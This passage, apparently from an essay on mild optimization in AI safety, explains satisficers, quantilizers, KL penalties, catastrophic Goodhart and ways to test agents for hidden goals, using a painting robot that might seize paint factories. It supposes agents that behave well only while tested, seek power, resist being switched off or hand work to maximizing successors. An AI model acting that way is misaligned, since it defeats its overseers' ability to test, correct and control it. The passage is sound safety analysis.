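Probes will give more warning in some cases than in others. Bush and colleagues examined their Sokoban network at regular points during training and found that readable plans appeared at about the same time as the ability to benefit from extra thinking time. In that case, probes wouldn't have revealed the skill much earlier than a behavioral test. They may give earlier warning of a tendency that another part of the network suppresses, as in the chess puzzles. If a painting robot's middle layers regularly rank seizing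 the factory first, but its last layers replace that with painting a careful coat, its work record will look mild. A designer who knew this would have a reason not to train the robot further on the raw score, since that could weaken the suppression in the last layers.

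## Changing the options and watching the response

The satisficer and the effort-penalized maximizer both give every car a careful coat, but only the maximizer would change its plan if the work became easy enough. A tester who can't read their programs can therefore tell them apart by making the work easier and watching whether the plan changes.

### The thermostat and the air conditioner

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if it learned that its actions affect the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would set new ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water as well as any agent could, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. Kenton and colleagues point out that a test based only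 on what a system actually does, such as Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, may classify the rock as an agent.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will learn to go left.

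Experimenters can also find out which things the mouse wants for their own sake. They arrange for it to get cheese equally often wherever it ends up, and then change how slippery the ice is. If the mouse no longer responds to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. A critic could run the same test on a robot that has started to acquire paint factories. If the robot stops acquiring them once owning a factory no longer makes a pink car more likely, it wanted them only as a means. The predictive score MEG can't distinguish between wanting something as a means and wanting it for its own sake.

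A thermostat fails the test. Levine imagines wiring one to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat switches on the air conditioner and keeps it running as the temperature falls. But designers who knew about the air conditioner would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the finished policy is frozen and generally doesn't.

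Including the training process in the analysis can expose a goal that the design seems to lack. Earlier researchers had proposed a recommendation system that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues note that developers commonly fit such models to data on past users. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the data would change, and so would the model and the policy that training produces. The whole system therefore adapts to how its recommendations influence people, even though its stated objective refers only to their original opinions.

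Alex Flint proposed a related account, in which an optimizing system is a part of the world that predictably moves toward a few target configurations. One can test for this by disturbing the system and seeing whether it returns. A marble in a bowl passes because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. The thermostat passes when someone opens a window, and fails only when someone changes what its signal does. Kenton and colleagues object that Flint's definition doesn't settle which part of the system is the agent. It also doesn't distinguish robustness people want, such as a painting robot recovering from a clogged spray gun, from robustness they fear, such as the robot recovering from its owner's attempt to switch it off.

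Kenton and colleagues' method can miss mild agents, because the proof that it finds the right agents assumes that every agent chooses optimally in every situation. In the example, each direction gives either a 0.7 or a 0.3 chance of cheese, wherever the cheese usually is. A mouse that is content with a 25% chance can therefore keep running right, just as the rock would. To reveal its goal, the experimenters would have to make a larger change, such as removing the ice as well as moving the cheese, which lowers the value of going right to 0.1. They also have to make sure the mouse can learn of the change, for example by repeating the trial many times.

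### What an agent must know to adapt

An agent that keeps doing well after many such changes must know a lot about how its environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove this for agents that make a single decision and have a known utility function. Testers may fix, flip or shift the value of any variable in the environment, hide some of the agent's observations, or choose among such changes at random. They tell the agent what they have done. The agent's *regret* is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the changed environment.

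If the agent's regret never exceeds δ, then in almost all environments its policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model is exact when δ is 0, and for small δ its errors grow at most in proportion to δ.

The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose a brush has utility 0.7, while a spray gun has utility 1 with thin paint and 0.2 with thick paint. Warm air never thickens the paint, but cold air does so with an unknown probability r. The testers make the air cold with probability α and tell the robot the value of α. The gun's expected utility is 1 − 0.8αr, so an optimal robot switches to the brush when

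1 − 0.8αr = 0.7, which gives r = 0.375/α.

If the robot switches at α = 0.5, then r is 0.75, and the testers have learned how cold affects paint just by watching which tool the robot picks up.

The testers learn less from a mild robot. If it accepts any tool whose expected utility is within 0.03 of the best, it may switch anywhere between α = 0.45 and α = 0.55, so they can only conclude that r is between about 0.68 and 0.83. But the theorem still applies, so an accurate causal model isn't a sign of a maximizer. A satisficer whose threshold is close to the highest achievable utility needs nearly as good a model to keep reaching that threshold.

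The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every relevant variable. It also excludes tasks in which the agent's action changes the variables that determine its utility, and these include most of what a robot does over several steps. Levine describes a follow-up by Richens, Everitt and Abel that covers such tasks. If an agent can handle goals made up of n smaller goals in sequence, testers can work out the probability of each change in the environment from its policy, with an error of order 1/√n, even if the agent usually fails. Levine adds that the original theorem doesn't show how, or whether, the model is represented inside the agent. Testers also can't use the theorem to discover an unknown goal, because they needed the utilities of the brush and the gun to calculate r.

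Richens and Everitt also prove that anyone with a good causal model of an environment can work out good policies for any other utility function over the same variables. An agent that adapts well therefore has much of the knowledge it would need to pursue a different goal.

### Making it easier to go too far

Blocking an agent's usual plan helps show whether it has a goal. To find out whether the agent is mild, testers should instead make extreme plans easier to find or carry out. A mild agent's behavior should then change very little.

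The testers might add a plan F to the five plans for getting a pink car. Plan F is to seize every paint factory in the country. It succeeds with probability 0.9999999 and takes 100,000 units of effort, and human painters choose it one time in a million. The testers might instead reduce the penalty per unit of effort by a factor of 20,000, or give the robot a thousand times as much computing power. The table gives the probability that the robot seizes at least one factory. The last row is for a robot that draws ten plans from the human distribution and uses the best one.

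| Robot | Original situation | Plan F added | Cheaper effort | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maximizer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent with effort penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Satisficer that checks plans in order of effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00101 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Best of ten draws | 0.001 | 0.00101 | 0.001 | 0.63 |

The plain maximizer's probability stays at 1, but the robot moves from one factory to all of them as soon as F is available. The last two robots are almost indistinguishable until they get more computing power, which lets each draw 10,000 plans. The quantilizer still picks at random from the best tenth, while the other robot uses a factory plan whenever it finds one.

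The effort-penalized robot shows a warning sign before it becomes dangerous. When the penalty for effort falls to a tenth of its original size, the robot switches from a careful coat to plan D, with its spare equipment and repeated checks. This switch is harmless, but it shows that the robot's restraint depends on the size of the penalty. A designer who sees it should ask how small the penalty could become once the robot is in use.

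If the programmers wrote the effort penalty into the robot's code as a fixed 0.01 per unit, cheaper electricity won't affect its choices. The testers would have to change that number or give the robot tools that reduce the effort each plan takes. Seizing the factory becomes the robot's best plan once doing so takes fewer than 3 units of effort instead of 1,000.

A capable agent might also realize it is being tested. A maximizer that expects its owners to shut it down for seizing a factory has a reason to paint carefully until the test is over. A bad result in these tests is therefore more informative than a good one.

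### How people search

Economists have run tests of this kind on people. *Search, choice, and revealed preference* (Caplin and Dean, 2011) explains why final choices alone don't show how someone searches. A person who passes over an option may dislike it or never have looked at it. Without further assumptions, any pattern of final choices fits a person who examines options one at a time and stops at the first one above a threshold. Caplin and Dean therefore propose recording how a person's provisional choice changes during the search.

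Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, did this with 76 students at New York University. The students saw lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written in words as a calculation with three or seven additions and subtractions. The amounts averaged about $4 and never exceeded $35. Students could change their selection at any time, but only the amount selected at a random moment within two minutes counted. They didn't know the moment in advance, so their best strategy was to switch whenever they found a better amount.

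The researchers collected data on 1,066 lists. In their final choices, the students missed the largest amount in 11% of the lists with ten short calculations and 81% of those with forty long ones. But their changes of mind were orderly. For almost 70% of the students, more than nine in ten switches were consistent with always moving to a larger amount.

The students also tended to stop once they had found an amount above some threshold. Caplin and colleagues estimated these thresholds for the 68 students who clearly searched one option at a time:

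| Length of calculation | 10 options | 20 options | 40 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three operations | $9.54 | $11.18 | $15.54 |
| Seven operations | $6.36 | $9.95 | $10.84 |

A fixed threshold for each kind of list correctly described about 86% of decisions to stop or continue when the calculations were short, and about 78% when they were long. Stopping at random would have matched 50%. A fixed time limit fit much worse, because students who found a large amount early stopped early.

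The idea that students examined every option but made arithmetic mistakes does not fit their choices well. Even if their errors had a standard deviation of more than $7, as the hardest lists would require, they would be expected to miss the best option only 44% of the time. With errors that large, they would also have switched to smaller amounts more often than they did.

A harder alternative to rule out is that the students were maximizing their winnings minus the cost of effort. Such a person should accept less when calculations are harder, and the students did. But the best threshold doesn't depend on how many options are on the list. If examining one more option costs k dollars' worth of effort, and we ignore the $35 limit, the best threshold r satisfies

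4e^(−r/4) = k.

The left side is the average gain from seeing one more amount. To explain the thresholds for short calculations, k would have to be about 37 cents with ten options and 8 cents with forty, even though each calculation was equally hard. A maximizer should also have lowered its threshold as time passed, because later selections were less likely to count. The researchers found little sign of this and suggest that the students may have followed a rule of thumb, as Herbert Simon proposed when he described satisficing in the 1950s.

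A critic could keep the maximizing explanation by assuming that the penalty for effort depends on the length of the list, but would need a reason for that assumption other than the results themselves.

Testers could run a similar experiment on an AI agent by recording its best plan so far and making it act on that plan at an unpredictable moment. If the agent already has a plan that works 99% of the time and keeps searching, it isn't using a threshold of 95%. If it stops, testers can make searching easier and see whether its threshold rises. They can do this without access to the agent's internal workings, as long as they can read its plans.

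### Mild agents with many possible goals

The tests so far keep the agent's goal fixed. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) changes the goal instead. It finds that agents needn't be optimal to favor keeping their options open, and this result covers several designs for mild optimization.

One example is a simplified version of Pac-Man that can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, Pac-Man gets a cherry, or Pac-Man gets an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. A maximizer dies only if death has utility 10, which happens in two of the six. A satisficer that picks at random among all endings worth at least 3 always survives if death has utility 0, and survives half the time in the other four cases. So no assignment makes the satisficer more likely to die than to survive.

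The same tendency appears in agents that choose better endings with higher probability, and even in agents that try to minimize utility. All of these agents are retargetable, because swapping the utilities of two endings can redirect them from one to the other. An agent that always heads for the ghost, whatever its utilities, is not retargetable.

This result doesn't depend on how hard an agent tries. Averaged over the six assignments, the maximizer, the satisficer, the minimizer and an agent that picks an ending at random all survive two times in three. Any rule that considers only the utilities, and treats equal ones alike, must reach each ending a third of the time on average, and two of the three endings involve staying alive. The calculation shows that adding a threshold doesn't remove the tendency to stay alive, but it doesn't show that the satisficer is a disguised maximizer, since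 the agent that picks at random survives just as often.

The satisficer that checks plans in order of effort isn't covered, because its choice depends on effort as well as utility. The result for quantilizers assumes that the base distribution gives every option the same probability. If the robot that can switch itself off or stay on in room A or room B is a quantilizer with equal base probabilities and q = 0.1, it always picks its favorite option, so it stays on for as many goals as a maximizer would. But if the trusted human would switch off 98% of the time and choose each room 1% of the time, the quantilizer can choose each room at most 10% of the time, so it switches off at least 80% of the time, whatever its goal.

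Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older algorithm, DQN, explored too poorly to learn to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for collecting items could send it elsewhere. A program that explores well can learn to fetch a sword from another room if the sword earns more reward than the key in the first room. An agent may therefore seem mild only because it can't yet find the extreme plans, which is another reason to repeat tests with more computing power.

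### Offering the agent a successor

The most revealing option to add may be one that lets a mild agent change the decision-maker, either by rewriting its own program or by building a second agent to take over the job. A way of deciding is *reflectively consistent* if an agent that uses it can approve of a successor that uses it too. It is *reflectively stable* if the agent prefers to keep using it and builds only successors that use it too.

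Satisficing is consistent but not stable, according to Arbital's *Other-izing*. A satisficer with threshold θ approves of any policy whose expected utility is at least θ. It expects a maximizing version of itself to reach θ too, so it approves of becoming a maximizer, though it doesn't prefer this to remaining a satisficer. A *meliorizer*, which gives up its current policy only for a better one, may prefer to become a maximizer, because this could raise its expected utility.

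Arbital notes that at many points in an agent's thinking, adding a step that takes the highest-ranked solution is as easy as adding one that takes a random high-ranked solution. A satisficer that writes its own helper programs could therefore accumulate maximizing parts without deciding to replace itself. Arbital makes an exception for a satisficer that uses only fixed, known algorithms and builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator.

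We can test how the mild designs respond by adding a sixth plan, G, to the original five for painting the car. In G, the robot hands the job to a second program that simply maximizes the chance of a pink car. Delegating takes the robot 2 units of effort, the same as a careful coat, and succeeds with probability 0.999999. The effort-penalized robot scores G at 0.979999 and the careful coat at 0.97, so it delegates. The second program then seizes the factory, and as in the earlier case of unrecorded effort, the first robot's penalty doesn't count the effort this takes.

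The satisficer that checks plans in order of effort might delegate too. The careful coat and G take the same effort and both exceed its threshold, so it picks whichever it checks first.

A designer can repair the penalty by counting the second program's effort as part of the first robot's. The total is then 1,002 units, and G scores about −9. But the robot then has to predict what its successor will do, which may be hard if the successor is capable. The stated goal on Arbital is for a plan's score to reflect all the optimization it causes, so that an agent could build only successors as mild as itself. How to measure this is an open problem.

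Testers can offer a handover safely if the second program isn't connected to anything. They can also estimate the robot's penalty per unit of effort by varying how much effort the handover takes. If the robot delegates only when the handover takes less than c units, the penalty is about 0.01/(c − 2). For the robot above, c is just under 3.

By contrast, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses G at most ten times as often as a human painter would. If painters hand a job to such a program once in 10,000 jobs, the quantilizer does so at most once in 1,000, however little effort that takes. This is why Arbital says that a quantilizer is not indifferent between remaining a quantilizer and rewriting itself as a maximizer.

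But the quantilizer doesn't penalize an option for being a maximizer. It ranks G at the top of its list, level with seizing the factory, and G's probability is low only because painters rarely choose it. If painters call in a subcontractor on one job in ten, and the robot's list of options doesn't distinguish a subcontractor from a maximizing program, G can fill the entire best tenth, and the robot then delegates every time.

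### Delegation over a thousand jobs

A probability of 0.001 is small for one job, but a robot may do thousands, and a successor that takes over may never give the work back. If the robot makes a fresh draw for each of 1,000 jobs, the chance that it delegates at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The human painter's chance is about 9.5%. For the robot's chance to be below 1%, painters would have to delegate less than about once in a million jobs.

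The protection is much weaker if a plan takes several steps and the robot makes a separate draw at each one. Suppose building a successor takes six unusual steps, and a painter has a 1 in 20 chance of continuing at each step. A painter completes all six about once in 64 million attempts. If the steps toward a successor always score highest, the quantilizer can raise the probability of each to one half. It then completes all six 1.6% of the time, a million times as often as the painter.

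The robot could instead draw once from complete plans for the entire sequence. The probability of building a successor would then be at most ten times the painter's, or about one in 6.4 million. But a single draw isn't always safer. If the robot plans all 1,000 jobs at once, the 9.5% of human plans that include a handover may be among the best, since a successor that takes over early improves every later job. Those plans could then fill nearly all of the best tenth, raising the robot's chance of delegating to as much as 95%, compared with 63% for separate draws.

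A larger q helps with the six steps. With q = 0.5, the robot can at most double the probability of each step, so it completes all six about once in a million attempts. But the larger q also makes the robot worse at painting. On the original five plans, its average chance of producing a pink car falls from 0.991 to 0.936.

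## Limiting how far the agent moves outcomes

When the painting robot used a larger q, it painted less reliably but was less likely to build a successor. A designer can use this tradeoff to define an agent as mild if, compared with a trusted source such as a human painter, it raises no outcome's probability by more than a set amount. The definition doesn't mention the agent's objective, so it can apply even if the agent maximizes something. The designer still has to work out how much the agent shifts the probabilities and how much harm that shift allows.

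### Measuring the shift in bits

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed measuring an agent's optimization power by how small a target it hits. One takes all the possible outcomes and finds the share that the agent ranks at least as high as the outcome it got. Then

optimization power = log₂(1 / that share),

so each extra bit means a target half the size. Yudkowsky counted outcomes equally, but one can also weight them by the base distribution. Human painters seize the paint factory (plan E) in one job out of 10,000, and no plan has a higher chance of success. Choosing E therefore takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. A careful coat is in the best fifth of what painters do, so it takes only 2.3 bits.

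This measure requires the agent's own ranking of outcomes, which may be what the critic and the designer disagree about. KL divergence doesn't require a ranking, because it only compares how often the agent and the trusted source choose each plan. Another measure is the largest factor by which the agent raises the probability of any plan. The table gives both measures, along with the expected harm if seizing the factory does 1,000 units of harm and the other plans do none. One unit of harm cancels the value of one pink car.

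| Policy | KL divergence from the human painter | Largest increase for any plan | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human painter | 0 bits | none | 0.1 |
| KL agent with β = 10 | 0.61 bits | 2.7 times (1.4 bits) | 0.27 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 2.4 bits | 10 times (3.3 bits) | 1 |
| Always a careful coat | 2.4 bits | 5.3 times (2.4 bits) | 0 |
| Seize the factory 98% of the time, otherwise leave the job to the forgetful colleague | 12.9 bits | 9,800 times (13.3 bits) | 980 |
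| Always seize the factory | 13.3 bits | 10,000 times (13.3 bits) | 1,000 |

The careful painter and the clumsy maximizer had the same predictive score, but here they are more than ten bits apart.

Limiting how far the robot's plans depart from a human painter's also limits how far its results do. If the robot makes no plan more than ten times as likely as the human does, then no result can become more than ten times as likely, because a result's probability is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the plans that can lead to it. But a limit on results doesn't limit plans. Suppose human painters use 1,024 orders of brushstrokes equally often and the robot always uses the same one. Its plans have shifted by 10 bits, but the cars look the same.

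The effort-penalized robot also gives every car a careful coat, so its measured shift is only 2.4 bits. The shift would jump to 13.3 bits if the penalty on effort became small enough. The quantilizer's cap is part of its decision rule and holds for any scoring function, provided the base distribution is right.

### The bound on expected harm

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proved that this cap limits expected harm, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. Let c(x) be the harm that plan x does, and assume it is never negative. A quantilizer chooses each plan with probability π(x) ≤ γ(x)/q, so

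E_π[c] = Σ π(x) c(x) ≤ Σ (γ(x)/q) c(x) = (1/q) E_γ[c].

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's. In the example, the human painter's expected harm is 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1, and the quantilizer's is 1, exactly ten times as much. The maximizer's is 1,000.

Ten times the harm may still be too much. This quantilizer gains 0.99 from painting and loses 1 from the factory, for an average of about −0.01. The human painter averages 0.80 − 0.1 = 0.70. If k is the base distribution's expected harm, a quantilizer can guarantee an average of

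E[U] − k/q.

With k = 0.1, the best choice is q = 0.7, which guarantees 0.78. Its only effect is to stop the robot from leaving the job to its colleague. If seizing the factory did 10 units of harm instead of 1,000, k would be 0.001, and the best choice would be q = 0.2. So the right q depends on how much harm the trusted source does, which designers may not know. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this problem and adds that raising the risk level will seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

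A quantilizer earns the highest expected utility of any method that keeps expected harm within ten times the base level for *every* possible harm function. One such function assigns 1 to a single plan and 0 to the rest, so the robot may choose that plan at most ten times as often as a painter would. The same limit applies to every other plan, and together these limits are exactly the quantilizer's caps. Taking the best of ten random draws also satisfies the caps, since the chance that a plan turns up in ten draws is at most ten times its base probability. But that method produces a pink car 98.1% of the time, compared with 99.1% for the quantilizer.

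The proof needs harm to be non-negative, because otherwise a hidden benefit in one plan could offset a hidden harm in another. Suppose nine tenths of human plans have a hidden benefit of 1, and the highest-scoring tenth have a hidden harm of 9. Human painters break even on hidden effects, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses 9 every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions. If hidden benefits have an upper limit but hidden harms don't, quantilizing is best. If harms have a limit but benefits don't, the best strategy is either copying people exactly or maximizing outright. If neither has a limit, only exact copying has any guarantee.

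Carey also trained agents on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned its score for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to travel. The maximizers got high scores but did badly at the intended tasks, and the quantilizers did better than them on all three. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the theorem's assumptions. These quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best human runs, so they only approximated the rule in the theorem.

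### Why a limit on the average is weaker

KL divergence is an average over everything the agent does, so an agent can make one rare plan far more likely without diverging much overall. Suppose a robot is allowed to diverge from the human painter by 2.35 bits, the quantilizer's figure before rounding. It could seize the factory in 23.6% of jobs and copy the painter in the rest. Its expected harm would be 236, compared with 1 for the quantilizer.

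More generally, if a trusted source does something with probability p, an agent limited to K bits of divergence can do it with a probability of at most

(K + 1) / log₂(1/p).

This shrinks very slowly as p falls. If painters seized the factory only once in a billion jobs, the robot with 2.35 bits could still do it about 9% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could do it at most once in 100 million jobs.

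An agent with a KL penalty has no reason to use its freedom this way unless its score strongly favors the factory, as it did when a bug gave E a score of 2. So a KL penalty works well only if the scores don't contain very large errors.

### Scores with heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when such errors are possible. The score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

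Such a policy raises the combined probability of all outputs that score above some large t to 10/t, which adds about 10 or more to the average score. Suppose scores exceed t with probability 1/t². With t = 1,000, the new policy gains about 20 points and diverges from the original by 0.08 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it gains the same 20 points but diverges by only 0.00015 nats. If scores exceeded t with probability e^(−t) instead, the policy would diverge by about 10 nats for either value of t.

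If the true value isn't heavy-tailed, a policy this close to the base model has almost the same average true value. All its extra score comes from rare outputs with huge errors. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimizing brings no more true value than leaving the base model alone.

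The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are networks that score a language model's text. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. The researchers then searched for strings that would score unusually high. Using the best one in 1% of replies would raise the average score by only about 0.02 while adding about 13 nats of divergence. Both reward models were small, and the researchers warn that future sources of reward could have heavier tails. Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents the problem, but it would give a stock-trading program, whose true gains and losses are heavy-tailed, no reason to avoid the largest losses.

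A quantilizer's cap rules out the construction, because the quantilizer can't make the extreme outputs more than 1/q times as likely as they are under the base distribution. But the cap doesn't make the score more informative. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random among all outputs scoring above a threshold, which is a quantilizer whose q is the share of outputs above the threshold. Under slightly stronger assumptions, with the error independent of the true value, they prove that the true value of the agent's outputs falls back to the base average as the threshold rises.

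For example, suppose half of all paint jobs are good (worth 1) and half are poor (worth 0), and each score includes an independent error that exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x of at least 1. Picking at random from the best-scoring jobs gives these results:

| Share of jobs kept (q) | Share of the kept jobs that are good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.625 | 80% |
| 0.18 | 69% |
| 0.011 | 55% |
| 0.0001 | 50.5% |

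Some selection helps because good jobs tend to score higher, but beyond some point the robot mostly selects for large errors. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, stricter selection would keep helping. About 87% of the top-scoring 9% of jobs would be good, as would about 98% of the top-scoring 0.07%.

Light tails aren't enough if the error depends on the true value. If a score is exact for very good and very bad replies but noisy for mediocre ones, the highest scores will go to mediocre replies whose errors happen to be large and positive. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence like this explains why researchers saw true performance fall under heavy optimization, even though reward models seem to have light tails. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the whole reason that training on human ratings has worked so far.

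### A little pressure toward an imperfect goal

Few researchers would expect to write down a perfect objective, so it matters whether an agent can do any good by pursuing a flawed one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a designer who has preferences over outcomes but can send the agent only a limited number of bits about them. The agent constructs a substitute objective from this message, then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy that does best by that objective.

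They compare the agent with two baselines. One is the best policy available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained robot, for instance, falls over, which is useless but harmless. The other is a highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal. They expect this agent to do much worse because it rearranges the world to suit its goal. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† set between the performance of the two baselines.

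Their first theorem gives the minimum number of bits the designer must supply to avoid catastrophe. Let ε be a small number reflecting how well an agent with an arbitrary goal does, and let p be the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. Then

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ ε),

where the last term compares two coins that come up heads with probabilities V† and ε. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. If any given outcome is possible in only one environment in a million, the objective has to pick out good outcomes for about a million different cases. Otherwise the agent is likely to find that its highest-ranked achievable outcome is one the designer never considered.

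The size of this requirement depends heavily on the numbers. With V† = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, the size of a small image file. Marklund and colleagues describe a much larger case, in which a coding agent runs the software for a power grid and an outcome is the entire record of what it observes. Specifying one such record might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of records.

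The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, which isn't true of human preferences. Someone who dislikes one blackout probably dislikes them all. A second theorem lets the designer group outcomes into categories of equal value, and p then becomes the chance of reaching the easiest category. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance could still be tiny. But if a broad category such as "the car is pink and nothing else has changed" can nearly always be reached, 1/p is close to 1 and the requirement mostly disappears. The result is therefore more informative about an agent with sweeping goals than about one with a single small job.

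Their third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker optimization. The agent now maximizes its flawed objective minus a KL penalty for departing from the best uninformed policies. If those policies sometimes differ in true value, then however few bits the designer can send, some objective and some positive level of optimization pressure together do better than they do. In the proof, the objective is a faint copy of the designer's preferences plus random noise. As pressure increases from zero, true value initially rises at a rate proportional to how much the policies differ, so a small amount of pressure must help.

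The robot's five plans show the same pattern. Suppose the score leaves out the 1,000 units of harm from seizing the factory, and the robot uses a KL penalty with β as the pressure:

| β | Chance of a pink car | Chance of seizing the factory | Average value after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.0001 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.00016 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.00027 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.027 | −26 |

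Anyone who tracked only the number of pink cars would see steady improvement. According to Goldilocks' Law, a good level of optimization pressure exists for some objective, but the law doesn't provide a way to find that level or imply that every flawed objective has one. If a score mostly rewards what the designer dislikes, even slight pressure makes things worse.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single wrong value can lead a powerful optimizer to the worst outcome. In one example, an agent controls a railway junction with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. Its values match the humans' on the other three settings, but it ranks the crash highest. With enough optimizing power, it will choose the crash almost every time. The paper also proves that if humans consider no state of a finite world perfect,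 a test that tolerates even one wrong value can pass an agent that ends in the worst possible state. These results are about unlimited optimizing power, and the paper recommends designs that limit it, such as quantilizers. If human dispatchers caused the crash once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cause it at most once in 100,000.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance where optimization turns harmful, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit. If that point can't be known in advance, a limit on the raw amount of optimization is hard to set, because developers can't tell whether the limit is low enough. The quantilizer's bound instead requires an estimate of how much harm the trusted source does, which developers can at least study before building the agent.

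### Checking the trusted source

Such an estimate can be hard to get. To be 95% confident that painters seize factories in no more than one job out of 10,000, a designer needs records of about 30,000 jobs, even if none of them show a seizure. With only 3,000 jobs and no seizures, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, expected harm would be 1 for the painters and up to 10 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

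In practice the base distribution would probably come from a network trained to imitate people, and the network could easily be wrong about very rare actions. The proof still holds, but it compares the robot with the network rather than the painters.

MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions already tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A tenfold increase in harm matters little when a painter's worst mistake is a scratched bumper, but it matters a great deal for a surgeon or a power grid operator.

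### Rare successes and common accidents

The cap applies to good results as well as bad ones. Suppose one in a million attempts by medical researchers produces a plan that leads to a cure. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose such a plan at most once in 100,000 attempts. To choose it reliably, the agent would need a q of about one in a million, and it could then do anything else that people do at least that often, including seizing a factory. Marklund and colleagues point out that much of the hope for very capable AI is that it will do things people don't know how to do. An agent that stays close to human behavior is unlikely to do such things.

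At the other extreme, a shift of a few bits is enough to cause harm if the harmful action is common. If painters skip the ventilation on one job in ten, and skipping it gets the job done more reliably, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may skip it every time, which is a shift of only 3.3 bits. The robot that always used the same order of brushstrokes shifted by 10 bits and hurt nobody. So we can't tell whether an agent is safe or dangerous from the number of bits alone. We also need to know what the trusted source does and how harmful that is.

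### Bounds over many steps

If an agent makes a separate draw at every step, the factors multiply, as they did when the robot could build a successor in six steps. Over 100 steps with q = 0.1, the agent could make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely, a shift of 332 bits. To keep the total factor at ten, it would have to use q = 0.977 at each step. It would then discard only the worst 2.3% of what a person might do, so it would improve very little on human behavior at any one step.

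An agent can use a single random draw to choose where it will stay for a long period. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes such an agent for settings in which some places give a falsely high reward. The agent wanders until it has visited every place, picks one at random from those whose observed reward was above a threshold, and stays there. Suppose a robot's reward reading is inflated only in the shower. If 20 rooms pass the threshold and the shower is one of them, the robot has a 1 in 20 chance of spending the rest of its time there, while a maximizer would go straight to the shower if the shower had the highest reading. The average loss per step approaches zero when only a small fraction of places have false readings. But if 15 of the 20 rooms had inflated readings, the robot would have a 3 in 4 chance of ending up in one of them.
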